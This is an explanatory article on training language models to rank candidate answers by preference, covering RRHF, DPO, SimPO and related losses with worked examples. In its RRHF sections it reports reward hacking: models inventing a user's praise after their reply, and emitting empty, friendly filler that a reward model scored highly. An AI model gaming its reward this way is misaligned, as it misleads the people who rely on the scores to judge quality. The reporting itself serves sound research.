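# Training language models to rank candidate answers by preference

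## Candidate pools, preference scores and models of ranking

Preference ranking further trains a language model that has already learned to write. For each prompt, developers collect several candidate answers and rate each one numerically for quality. They then adjust the model until the probabilities it assigns to the answers put them in the same order as the ratings. Preference-ranking methods need fewer components than reinforcement learning, the better-known way of training on preferences. They differ mainly in how they turn probabilities into scores and how they penalise a wrong order.

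The K answers to one prompt form the candidate pool. Each answer's preference score is a number that rates its quality. The score can come from people, an AI judge, an automatic checker (such as a program that runs generated code against tests) or a reward model, a separate network that learns from human comparisons to score answers. Developers compute a different number, the model score, from the probability that the model being trained gives to the answer. This model is also called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a probability distribution over actions, which here are answers to a prompt.

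### The probability of a whole answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18.

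Products like this shrink fast. An answer of 200 tokens at 0.8 each has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so in practice everyone adds logarithms instead:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, y_t is its t-th token, and π is the policy. For the 200-token answer, the sum is about −44.6. Developers can use the same method to compute the probability the model assigns to text written by a person or another model, so a candidate pool can mix answers from several sources.

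Supervised fine-tuning starts with a model that has learned to predict ordinary text. Developers show it prompts with good answers that people have written, and directly raise the log probability of each answer, token by token. The model learns to imitate those answers.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, described a gap in training models to summarise news by imitation. A model that fitted its training summaries perfectly would give zero probability to every other summary, including the good ones, and the training doesn't teach it which of two imperfect summaries is better. To see how much this mattered, they had BART, a pre-trained model then common in summarisation, generate candidate summaries, and picked out the best and the worst by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. The best scored about 54 on ROUGE-1, the version that counts single words, and the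 worst about 33. BART gave the better summary the higher probability only 54.8% of the time, slightly better than chance.

Many requests, like those for a summary, allow more than one valid answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used an OpenAI model to sort 37,426 short English queries from logs of real conversations, and found that 26,070 allow several valid answers and 8,817 allow only one. "Write a metaphor about time" has no single correct answer, though some metaphors are plainly better than others. When 25 annotators judged the same two answers to an open-ended query, they often disagreed about which was better. A preference score for such an answer therefore depends partly on who judged it.

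### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known way to train on judgements of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that much later work takes as its starting point. They were at OpenAI, and their models went by the name InstructGPT. The recipe has three steps:

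1. Contractors write demonstrations, and developers fine-tune a pre-trained model on them. InstructGPT's set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors rank answers that the models have produced, and developers train a reward model to predict those preferences. This set had about 33,000 prompts.
3. The fine-tuned model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy towards higher scores.

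Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

To collect comparisons faster, the InstructGPT team had labellers rank between four and nine answers to each prompt instead of judging two at a time. The team then split each ranking into pairs (six from four answers, 36 from nine) and trained the reward model on those. At first they shuffled all the pairs together, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data because pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training example solved the problem. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

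Training does not use the rankings directly after step two. In PPO, the reward model gives each answer a single score, which does not depend on the other answers a labeller once saw beside it.

Step three also needs a brake. A reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from, and a policy that chases its scores without limit can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The usual measure of that movement is the KL divergence:

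$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. Suppose only two answers were possible and the reference model gave each a probability of 0.5. A policy at 0.7 and 0.3 would have a KL divergence of 0.08, and one at 0.99 and 0.01 would have a divergence of 0.64. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write the goal of the third step as the expected reward minus β times this divergence, so β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. They add that, besides addressing the reward model's limited range, the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

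### Ranking as the target

The ranking approach trains the policy more directly, using the order of the answers in a pool and no reinforcement learning. Of any two answers, the one with the higher preference score should also have the higher model score. A reward model may still supply the preference scores.

Work on summarisation developed this idea for language models. Liu and colleagues found that BART put its best and worst summaries in the right order in only 54.8% of pairs. Training it with an added loss that penalised pairs in the wrong order raised that share to 79.6%. The model also wrote better summaries, and one of their tests suggests that this was because it could choose better among candidates. The test used beam search, a common way of generating text that keeps several partial answers as it goes and returns a highly probable one. Widening the search from 4 candidates to 100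 lowered the original BART's ROUGE-1 score from 44.3 to 42.8, because the wider search found more poor summaries that BART could not distinguish from good ones. The retrained model's score rose from 47.8 to 48.2 over the same range.

Preference scores can come from different sources. Liu and colleagues replaced ROUGE with BERTScore, which compares meaning instead of counting shared words, and the model improved on both measures. *BRIDO* (2025) ranked candidates by how much they resembled one another, without using the human-written summary, on the theory that an invented detail seldom appears in most of the candidates.

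The summarisation work builds on learning to rank, an older field that grew up around web search and other kinds of document retrieval. A search engine scores each document for a given query and sorts the documents by score. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, explain why training such a system takes some care. The natural measure of error is whether the sorted list is right, but a small change in a score usually leaves the order, and therefore the error, unchanged until two documents suddenly swap places. Gradient-based training needs an error that responds to small changes, so the field developed smooth substitutes, from which most of the ranking losses for language models descend.

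The substitutes were pointwise, pairwise or listwise. Pointwise methods predict each document's relevance separately, while pairwise methods classify which of two documents is better. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007) objected in *Learning to Rank* that the pairwise approach ignores that a ranking is a prediction about a list. They proposed listwise methods, which take the whole list as one training example. Almost the same dispute between pairs and lists arose in work on language models. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, applied the pairwise loss used for summaries to chat assistants, and *Beyond Pairs* (2026) describes two other methods, PRO and LiPO, as learning to rank over ordered lists of answers.

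A search engine's scoring function only has to sort documents, but a language model also has to write them. Liu and colleagues found that a model tuned on the ranking loss alone could pick good summaries but could no longer generate them, so they had to keep the ordinary fine-tuning loss as well.

### A pool of four answers

Suppose that a prompt has four candidate answers with these scores:

| Answer | Preference score | Model score |
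| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.4 |

The model scores stand for whatever quantity a given method computes from the model's probabilities. The two columns are on different scales, so only the order of the answers can be compared, not A's 0.9 with its 0.2. The order is A, B, C, D by preference and B, A, C, D by model score. The model orders five of the six pairs correctly, a ranking accuracy of 83%, but its one mistake is to put B above A, the best answer in the pool.

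An answer's rank depends on the other answers in its pool. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) gives a formula for the probability of an answer appearing at a given rank when K answers are drawn independently and sorted by quality. For the top answer in a pool of four, the formula multiplies the ordinary probability of drawing that answer by 4F³, where F is the share of all possible draws that are no better than it. This factor is 0.5 for a middling answer (F = 0.5) and 2.9 for one at the 90th percentile. The top answer in even a small pool is therefore usually well above the model's average, but it will still be poor if every answer in the pool is poor.

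### From scores to probabilities of preference

To train on an order, most methods need a formula that links scores to the chance of seeing that order. For two answers the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. With s for an answer's score,

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

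where the symbol ≻ means "is preferred to". Equal scores give 0.5. With the model scores of the example, the difference is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the probability of A over B is 1/(1 + e^0.3), or about 0.43. The preference scores put A first, so training should push this number above one half, by raising A's score, lowering B's, or both. InstructGPT's reward model uses the same formula, with the reward model's own outputs as the scores.

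The Plackett-Luce model extends this to a complete ranking. Imagine someone choosing the best of the four answers, setting it aside, choosing the best of the remaining three, and so on. At each step the chance of picking an answer is its exponentiated score divided by the sum for all the answers still in play:

$$P(A \succ B \succ C \succ D) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}+e^{s_C}+e^{s_D}} \times \frac{e^{s_B}}{e^{s_B}+e^{s_C}+e^{s_D}} \times \frac{e^{s_C}}{e^{s_C}+e^{s_D}}$$

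The last answer is the only one left, so its factor is 1. In the first step, A's share is 1.22 out of 4.45, or 0.27, while B's is 0.37. Four answers have 24 possible rankings, and the probabilities the formula gives them add up to 1. With only two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) uses it for a labeller who ranks all K answers at once, as InstructGPT's labellers did. Xia and colleagues had already turned it into a loss function for search. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it and adds a correction for rankings that may be wrong.

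Both models make the strong assumption that the odds between two answers do not depend on what else is in the pool. Suppose that readers split evenly between A and B, and someone adds a near-copy of B. If all three answers have equal scores, each has a one-in-three chance of coming first, so A's chance falls from a half to a third. But readers who preferred A would still prefer it, and the two copies would share the other half. This matters in practice because pools from a single model often contain many near-copies. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers per query from each of many models and measured how similar they were, on a scale where random pairs of answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, the average similarity was above 0.8.

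*Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (Nagpal, 2025) shows that Plackett-Luce is mathematically the same as a standard model of survival times in medical statistics, and so has the same restrictions. Plackett-Luce suits cases where one answer is better than another across the whole range of opinion, but it is likely to misjudge an answer that some readers love and others hate. Such answers are common on polarising subjects.

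The formulas also constrain how a method may define its scores. They use only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score in a pool changes nothing. Rafailov and colleagues use this to cancel a term they cannot compute. Doubling the four model scores, however, keeps their order but lowers the probability of A over B from 0.43 to 0.35, and multiplying them by ten lowers it to 0.05. The same mistake then looks far more confident, and a loss built on these probabilities will correct it more strongly.

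## Turning a model's probabilities into scores for answers

The ranking formulas need one number per answer. Developers can use the answer's average log probability per token, or they can compare its probability under the model being trained with its probability under either the reference model or the model that wrote it. The choice can reverse the model's ranking of answers, and it affects how training treats long answers, how far the model drifts from its starting point and how much memory training takes.

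### Average log probability per token

The log probability of the whole answer makes a poor score because every token adds a negative number. The 200-token answer at 0.8 per token scored −44.6. One of 50 tokens would score −11.2, though the model finds both equally natural word by word. Dividing by the number of tokens, known as length normalisation, gives both answers −0.22. Yuan and colleagues use this average in RRHF:

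$$s(x, y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where |y| is the number of tokens. PRO, which Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, has the same score.

Computing the score requires only the model being trained. Standard PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that predicts how good the answer will be. RRHF needs one, or two if a reward model scores new answers during training.

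This score has no term that keeps the policy close to its starting model. Yuan and colleagues argue that the KL penalty serves no purpose when the model generates its candidates before training starts. That is partly right, since a policy that generates no new answers during training cannot discover text that the reward model overrates, but the policy can still move away from its starting model. They measured the perplexity of answers under GPT-2, which is higher when GPT-2 gives the text a lower probability. RRHF raised perplexity from 21 to 67 for LLaMA, but only from 14.3 to 14.8 for Alpaca, a LLaMA model already tuned to follow instructions. PPO, which has the penalty, also doubled LLaMA's perplexity, to 43, so the starting model seems to have mattered more than the penalty. RRHF and PRO also keep an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the best answer in the pool.

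### From a reward to a log ratio

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, derives its score from the goal of RLHF's third step, the expected reward r minus the KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

The derivation has four steps.

1. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, so both terms fit inside one expectation. Dividing by β and reversing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum:

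$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

2. Now define a new distribution that reweights the reference model's answers by their reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalising constant Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In terms of π*, the quantity to minimise is the KL divergence of π from π*, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence has its minimum, zero, when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore π*.

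3. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

4. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and for two answers to the same prompt the term β log Z(x) is identical. It cancels.

What remains is a score that developers can compute for any answer, with the policy in training in place of π*:

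$$s(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

Rafailov and colleagues call the log ratio the implicit reward. Up to a constant for each prompt, it is the reward for which the current policy would already be optimal. DPO puts the log ratio into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the constant cancels, and trains the policy to make the preferences in the data more probable, with no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, the log ratio can represent any reward function up to such a constant, so DPO loses no generality by using it. The constant also cancels in the Plackett-Luce model. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses the same score for every answer in a list.

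A case with only three possible answers shows the result at work:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Best policy, β = 4 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

At β = 1 the log ratios are −0.33, 0.67 and −1.33. Each is the answer's reward minus log Z(x), which is 1.33, so the differences between the log ratios equal the differences in reward.

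### What β does

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. At β = 4, answer 2 has the highest reward but is still less probable than answer 1, even though the policy is exactly optimal. The objective behind DPO therefore doesn't guarantee that the best answer is the most probable one.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the same symbol, β, also scales the difference between the two answers' log ratios in the DPO loss. For the Bradley-Terry formula to give the preferred answer a 90% chance, the scaled difference must be 2.2. The log ratios must therefore differ by 4.4 at β = 0.5 and by 22 at β = 0.1, so a smaller β makes training push the policy further before the loss levels off.

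*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarises experiments on this effect that used Mistral 7B and AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Weakening the constraint raised the score from 12.36 to 16.25, but weakening it further lowered the score. Using a stronger, compatible reference model raised the score to 20.25, while an incompatible one, Llama 3, gave poorer results.

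β is not a hard limit on drift. Suppose the data always show the same answer winning a comparison. The Bradley-Terry probability reaches 1 only when the difference in scores is infinite, so the loss keeps pushing the two answers apart whatever β is. *SLIME* (2026) recounts this objection, which Azar and colleagues raised along with an alternative called IPO. IPO trains the difference between the log ratios towards a fixed number, and so gives training a place to stop.

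### One pool, several rankings

The model scores in the pool of four answers (0.2, 0.5, −0.1 and −0.4) could be DPO scores with β = 0.1. Here are log probabilities and lengths that would produce them:

| Answer | Tokens | Log probability, reference | Log probability, policy | Average per token, policy | β × log ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | −40 | −38 | −0.38 | 0.2 |
| B | 120 | −65 | −60 | −0.50 | 0.5 |
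| C | 75 | −50 | −51 | −0.68 | −0.1 |
| D | 85 | −30 | −34 | −0.40 | −0.4 |

The log ratio ranks B first and D last, while raw probability ranks D first and B last because the policy is about 200 billion times more likely to write D word for word than B. Average log probability per token gives a third order, A, D, B, C. Judged against the preference scores, the model orders five of the six pairs correctly by log ratio, four by average log probability and two by raw probability. A claim about how well a model ranks answers is therefore hard to interpret unless the score is defined.

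A log ratio shows what training has changed. D may be a stock reply to which any language model would give a high probability, and comparing with the reference model removes that advantage. But the finished model generates answers without the reference model. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) makes this argument against DPO. In almost half of the training pairs that a DPO model ordered correctly by log ratio, the model gave the worse answer the higher average log probability.

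Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, trace part of the mismatch to pairs on which the reference model favours the worse answer. If the reference model's log probability is 3 lower for the better answer than for the worse one, and training narrows the policy's gap to 1, the policy still favours the worse answer even though the log ratio has improved by 2. With β = 1, DPO's correction is then 12% of its maximum, compared with 73% for a loss that ignores the reference model. Pairs on which the reference model favours the worse answer made up about 45% of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, even when the reference model had itself gone through preference training.

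HyPO ignores the reference model on pairs where it disagrees with the preference label, and keeps it on the rest. With Llama 3 8B, HyPO won 34.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for answer length, against 24.3% for DPO and 30.7% for SimPO. However, the reference model in that test had already been trained with SimPO. With the ordinary reference model, HyPO won 29.3%, well above DPO but slightly below SimPO. The method also assumes that the preference labels are right. When a label is wrong and the reference model correctly disagrees with it, HyPO pushes the model harder towards the mistake than DPO would.

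### Dropping the reference model, or only the length effect

SimPO scores an answer by its average log probability per token, multiplied by a β of about 2 to 2.5. Its Bradley-Terry loss also includes a set margin by which the better answer's score should exceed the other's. In the main comparison on Mistral 7B, Meng and colleagues report a length-corrected win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2, against 15.1% for DPO. Without the division by length, SimPO's win rate fell to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. When the better answer is the longer one, its summed log probability tends to start lower, so training inflates the probability of long sequences to compensate.

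Removing the margin instead lowered SimPO to 16.8%, so most of its lead over DPO in this comparison depended on the margin rather than the score. When both methods started from an instruction-tuned version of Mistral, SimPO without the margin scored 30.9% and DPO scored 26.8%, which is better evidence that the score itself helps.

The log ratio partly offsets the effect of length, because a long answer is improbable under both models. On held-out data, Meng and colleagues found that the correlation between answer length and average log probability was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. DPO still adds up the changes in each token's log probability without dividing by length. If training raises the log probability of every token by 0.02, the log ratio is 1 for an answer of 50 tokens and 4 for one of 200.

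Developers can fix this without giving up the reference model by dividing the log ratio by the number of tokens. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes this variant, LN-DPO, as more stable in training and less prone to long answers. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses the same score with β = 5. For an answer of 200 tokens, this is equivalent to a β of 0.025 on the summed log ratio, which is a weaker constraint than the 0.05 in LiPO. Values of β can therefore be compared only between methods that treat length the same way. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also offers a per-token version that keeps the reference model.

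Dropping the reference model saves a modest amount of time and memory. In a test with Llama 3 8B, SimPO cut running time by roughly 20% and peak memory per processor by about 10%. Meng and colleagues concede that DPO could match the memory figure if developers ran the reference model separately. In offline training the answers never change, so the reference model only needs to process them once, before training. When training uses fresh answers, it must process those too. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that a frozen model needs no gradient computation but must still process every new answer in full.

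SimPO models stayed reasonably close to their starting point without a penalty for drift. Meng and colleagues attribute this to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models, but warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

Keeping the reference model in the score doesn't prevent a related problem, which is that the probabilities of both answers can fall during training. Because Z(x) cancels, DPO controls only the gap between the two answers, and SimPO also controls only the gap. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three answers at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, where the data prefer the second to the first and don't include the third. If training moves the first two to 0.1 and 0.2, the model has learned the preference, but the third answer now has a probability of 0.7. The paper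 adds a penalty that keeps the pair's combined length-normalised probability near its value under the reference model. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by more than 20% in relative terms and general benchmark scores by more than 9%. The penalty improved the trade-off between the two for both DPO and SimPO, although it requires SimPO to use a reference model, which SimPO otherwise doesn't need.

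### Log ratio to the model that wrote the answers

When the model writes new answers throughout training, the version that wrote the current pool can take the reference model's place. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Listwise Policy Optimization*, define the score as

$$s(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_b(y \mid x)}$$

where π_b is the policy as it stood when it produced the pool. They use per-token averages for the log probabilities, which removes the direct effect of length. At the moment of sampling the two models are identical, so A, B, C and D would all score 0 whatever their quality, and the model would have no ranking of them at all. The scores record only what training on this pool has changed since.

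The log probabilities under π_b are fixed once the pool exists, so the trainer can store them and needn't keep a copy of the original model loaded. However, comparing against π_b limits drift from the original model less strongly, because π_b changes with every new pool. Qu and colleagues show this for an idealised version in which each round reaches its optimum exactly. A parameter τ replaces β within each round, and the policy after t rounds is the same as that from a single KL-limited optimisation with β = τ/t. In the three-answer example, two rounds at τ = 1 give the row for β = 0.5, and further rounds move nearly all the probability to answer 2.

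A method that samples new answers during training can compare the model with either a fixed or a changing reference. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) lists examples of both. The training of Kimi K1.5 and K2, two Chinese language models, uses the current policy in the ratio. A method called OAPL replaces its reference model from time to time, while an online form of IPO samples new answers but keeps the original reference model throughout.

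## Comparing every pair in the pool

Once every answer in a pool has a model score, the simplest way to train on the ranking is to split the ranking into pairs and penalise those the model puts in the wrong order. RRHF does this using the average log probability per token as the score.

### RRHF step by step

Yuan and colleagues train a model as follows:

1. For each prompt, collect answers from any mix of sources. They can come from the model itself, other models or people, and some can be bad.
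2. Give each answer i a preference score r_i.
3. Compute the model score p_i of each answer under the model in training.
4. Wherever the worse answer of a pair has the higher model score, add the difference between the two scores to the ranking loss.
5. Add an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the answer with the highest preference score, and update the model on the sum.

In symbols, with y* for the best answer in the pool,

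$$L_{rank} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j), \qquad L_{ft} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}), \qquad L = L_{rank} + L_{ft}$$

In the running example, the model scores are 0.2, 0.5, −0.1 and −0.4 for A, B, C and D. Only A and B are in the wrong order, so the ranking loss is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. This loss pushes A's score up and B's down equally, and does not use the scores of C and D. With the averages per token from the previous section (−0.38, −0.50, −0.68 and −0.40), the model wrongly scores D above B and C. The loss is then 0.10 for the pair B and D plus 0.28 for C and D, or 0.38.

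RRHF's ranking loss simplifies the one in BRIO, where Liu and colleagues required the better summary to score higher than the worse one by a margin that grew with the distance in rank: λ for neighbours, 2λ for summaries two places apart, and so on. Yuan and colleagues dropped the margin because tuning λ takes time and the results were good without it. But without a margin, a model can bring the ranking loss to zero by giving every answer the same score. Only the fine-tuning loss, which favours the best answer, discourages this.

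The best weighting of the losses also differed. BRIO did best with the ranking loss multiplied by 100, while Yuan and colleagues got worse results with weights of 10 and 100 than with equal weights.

### Where the candidates come from

Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF on LLaMA and Alpaca, each with 7 billion parameters, using Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. Each conversation in the dataset has two possible replies, one of which people preferred. A reward model trained on the same data ranked the candidates and also scored the finished models. Its scale is arbitrary, most scores are negative, and higher is better. Before RRHF training, Alpaca averaged −1.18, already above the −1.24 average for the replies people had preferred.

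Most pools held six answers, four from the starting model and two from the dataset. The results for Alpaca were:

| Candidates | Average reward in the pools | Average reward of the best candidate | Reward of the trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset only | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Diverse beam search only | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Beam search and dataset | −1.31 | −1.00 | −1.03 |
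| Diverse beam search and dataset | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| The same, second round | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| The same, third round | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

Diverse beam search is a version of beam search that discourages similar candidates. In later rounds, the model trained in the previous round generated the new candidates.

Training on the dataset's answers alone made Alpaca worse. Given identical pools, LLaMA (which started at −1.89) and a version of Alpaca already fine-tuned on the dataset (−1.46) both finished at −1.31, as Alpaca did.

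Adding the dataset's answers to Alpaca's own lowered the average quality of the pools but raised the quality of the best candidate, and the trained model improved from −1.08 to −1.02. Poor answers probably do little harm because the loss uses them mainly as something to rank below the rest.

Beam search and diverse beam search showed no clear difference for Alpaca. Three repeat runs with diverse beam search scored between −1.01 and −1.05, a wider spread than the gap between the two methods. For LLaMA, plain beam search was better (−1.27 against −1.34) and left perplexity at 17. The rise to 67 described in the previous section came with diverse beam search, so the candidates caused at least part of it. Random sampling, which is not in the table, gave Alpaca −0.96 in a single round, as good as two rounds of diverse beam search.

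### What the ranking loss adds

RRHF combines a ranking loss with fine-tuning on the best answer in each pool. Yuan and colleagues removed the ranking loss in a run with beam search candidates. Alpaca's reward rose from −1.18 to −1.14 in that run, compared with −1.03 when the ranking loss was included, so fine-tuning on the best answer alone produced only about a quarter of the gain.

In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern when they trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. They sampled eight summaries per post and had a separate model compare them. That ranking model preferred the original model's summaries to human-written ones 45% of the time. Fine-tuning on the best of the eight raised the figure to 65%, and SLiC-HF, which trains on better and worse summaries together, raised it to about 86%. This measure favours SLiC-HF because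 the ranking model also chose the training pairs, but people also preferred its summaries. Shown four summaries of each of 100 posts, they chose SLiC-HF's 73% of the time and the one from fine-tuning on the best summaries 5% of the time. SLiC-HF's summaries were longer, but people still preferred them among summaries of similar length.

The ranking loss can also lower accuracy when the preference scores are bad. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) trained a small Qwen model on problems it already solved every time, ranking its correct solutions by quality. They used a variant of RRHF that gives more weight to pairs with a large difference in preference score. On long sums, ranking solutions by how certain the model was of each token raised accuracy from 11% to 29%, compared with 19% for ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions. But on GSM8K, a set of school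 mathematics problems, ranking solutions by the model's own judgements lowered accuracy from 68% to 55%. Those judgements tended slightly to contradict a stronger model's.

### Does RRHF learn the best of n?

Yuan and colleagues call RRHF a best-of-n learner. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers every time someone uses the model and keeps the one with the highest preference score. They argue that RRHF moves this extra computation into training, so that a single answer from the trained model is about as good as the best candidate in a training pool.

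In the first round, the trained model scored −1.02, close to the best candidates' average of −0.95. The gap was as small or smaller in the other single-round runs in the table. Sampling four answers from untrained Alpaca and keeping the best gave −0.97, almost the same as RRHF with random sampling.

By the third round, however, the best candidates' reward had reached −0.65 and the model's only −0.94. Part of this gap may come from how the team measured it. Some models had learned to continue past the end of their reply and invent an exchange in which the user calls the answer harmless and helpful, which the reward model scored highly. Yuan and colleagues cut these additions from the test answers but not from the training candidates. They report that without the cut, the model's reward stayed close to that of the best candidates. If so, the model was still learning to match the best of n candidates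 in the later rounds, but some of those candidates scored highly because of the invented praise. The second round did improve the answers somewhat. In 100 comparisons with the first round, human judges preferred the second round's answers 10 times and called the other 90 ties.

The formula given for the claim doesn't match what the experiments measured:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R(x,y)\right] = \max_i \; \mathbb{E}_{y_i \sim \rho_i}\left[R(x,y_i)\right]$$

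Here ρ_i is the i-th source of answers and R is the reward. The right-hand side is the average reward of the best single source. Suppose one source scores 0.9 and 0.1 on two prompts, and another scores 0.1 and 0.9. Each source averages 0.5, so the formula gives 0.5, but choosing the best answer to each prompt gives an average of 0.9. The table's best-candidate column uses the best answer to each prompt.

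A model trained with fine-tuning alone scored −1.14, while the best candidates averaged −1.00, and adding the ranking loss closed most of that gap. The ranking loss would be unnecessary if the model fitted the fine-tuning loss perfectly, because it would then reproduce the best candidate for every training prompt.

### Fresh answers during training

In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues generated new candidates throughout training, using a copy of the current model that they updated every 32 steps. The reward climbed quickly to 0.34, far above any other run, while perplexity rose to 64. When they read the answers, they found friendly, empty text that the reward model scored highly whatever the question. The answers thanked the user, expressed pleasure at having helped and offered more help.

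They then subtracted a KL penalty from each preference score:

$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = r(x,y) - c \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where ρ is the starting model and c sets the strength of the penalty. With c = 0.01 the reward was −0.86, the best of any run that produced sensible text, and perplexity was 20. The penalty works by changing the order of the pool. In the running example, the log ratios of A, B, C and D are 2, 5, −1 and −4. At c = 0.01 the penalised scores are 0.88, 0.55, 0.51 and 0.14, and the order stays the same. At c = 0.1 they are 0.7, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5. B drops from second place to last because its probability has risen the most since training began.

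The penalty requires a reference model and a coefficient to tune, which adds back some of the complexity RRHF was meant to avoid. Sampling during training took about 30 hours, compared with 4 to 6 hours of training on candidates prepared in advance (plus another 4 to 6 to generate them).

In a second experiment, GPT-2 completed film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. Sampling during training without a penalty raised the reward to 0.99, compared with 0.86 for the offline version, but the model began ending different reviews with "It's a great film and I highly recommend it to anyone." Perplexity was about 32 in both runs, so it didn't reveal this repetition. A penalty with c = 0.1 lowered the reward to 0.64, not far above the 0.54 of the fine-tuned model that training started from.

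### Adding a margin

RRHF stops working on a pair as soon as its order is right, even if the two scores are almost equal. SLiC, which Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, developed for tasks such as summarisation, asks for a clear lead. For a better answer y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, its loss is

$$\max\left(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) + \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\right)$$

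This is a hinge loss, which falls linearly as the lead grows and is zero once the lead reaches the margin δ. SLiC uses the log probability of the whole answer, without dividing by length. SLiC-HF, the later version trained on human preferences, set δ to 1, so the loss was zero only when the better answer was at least 2.7 times as probable as the worse one. It used only seven of the 28 possible pairs among the eight summaries, taken from a knockout tournament in which the ranking model picked the winners.

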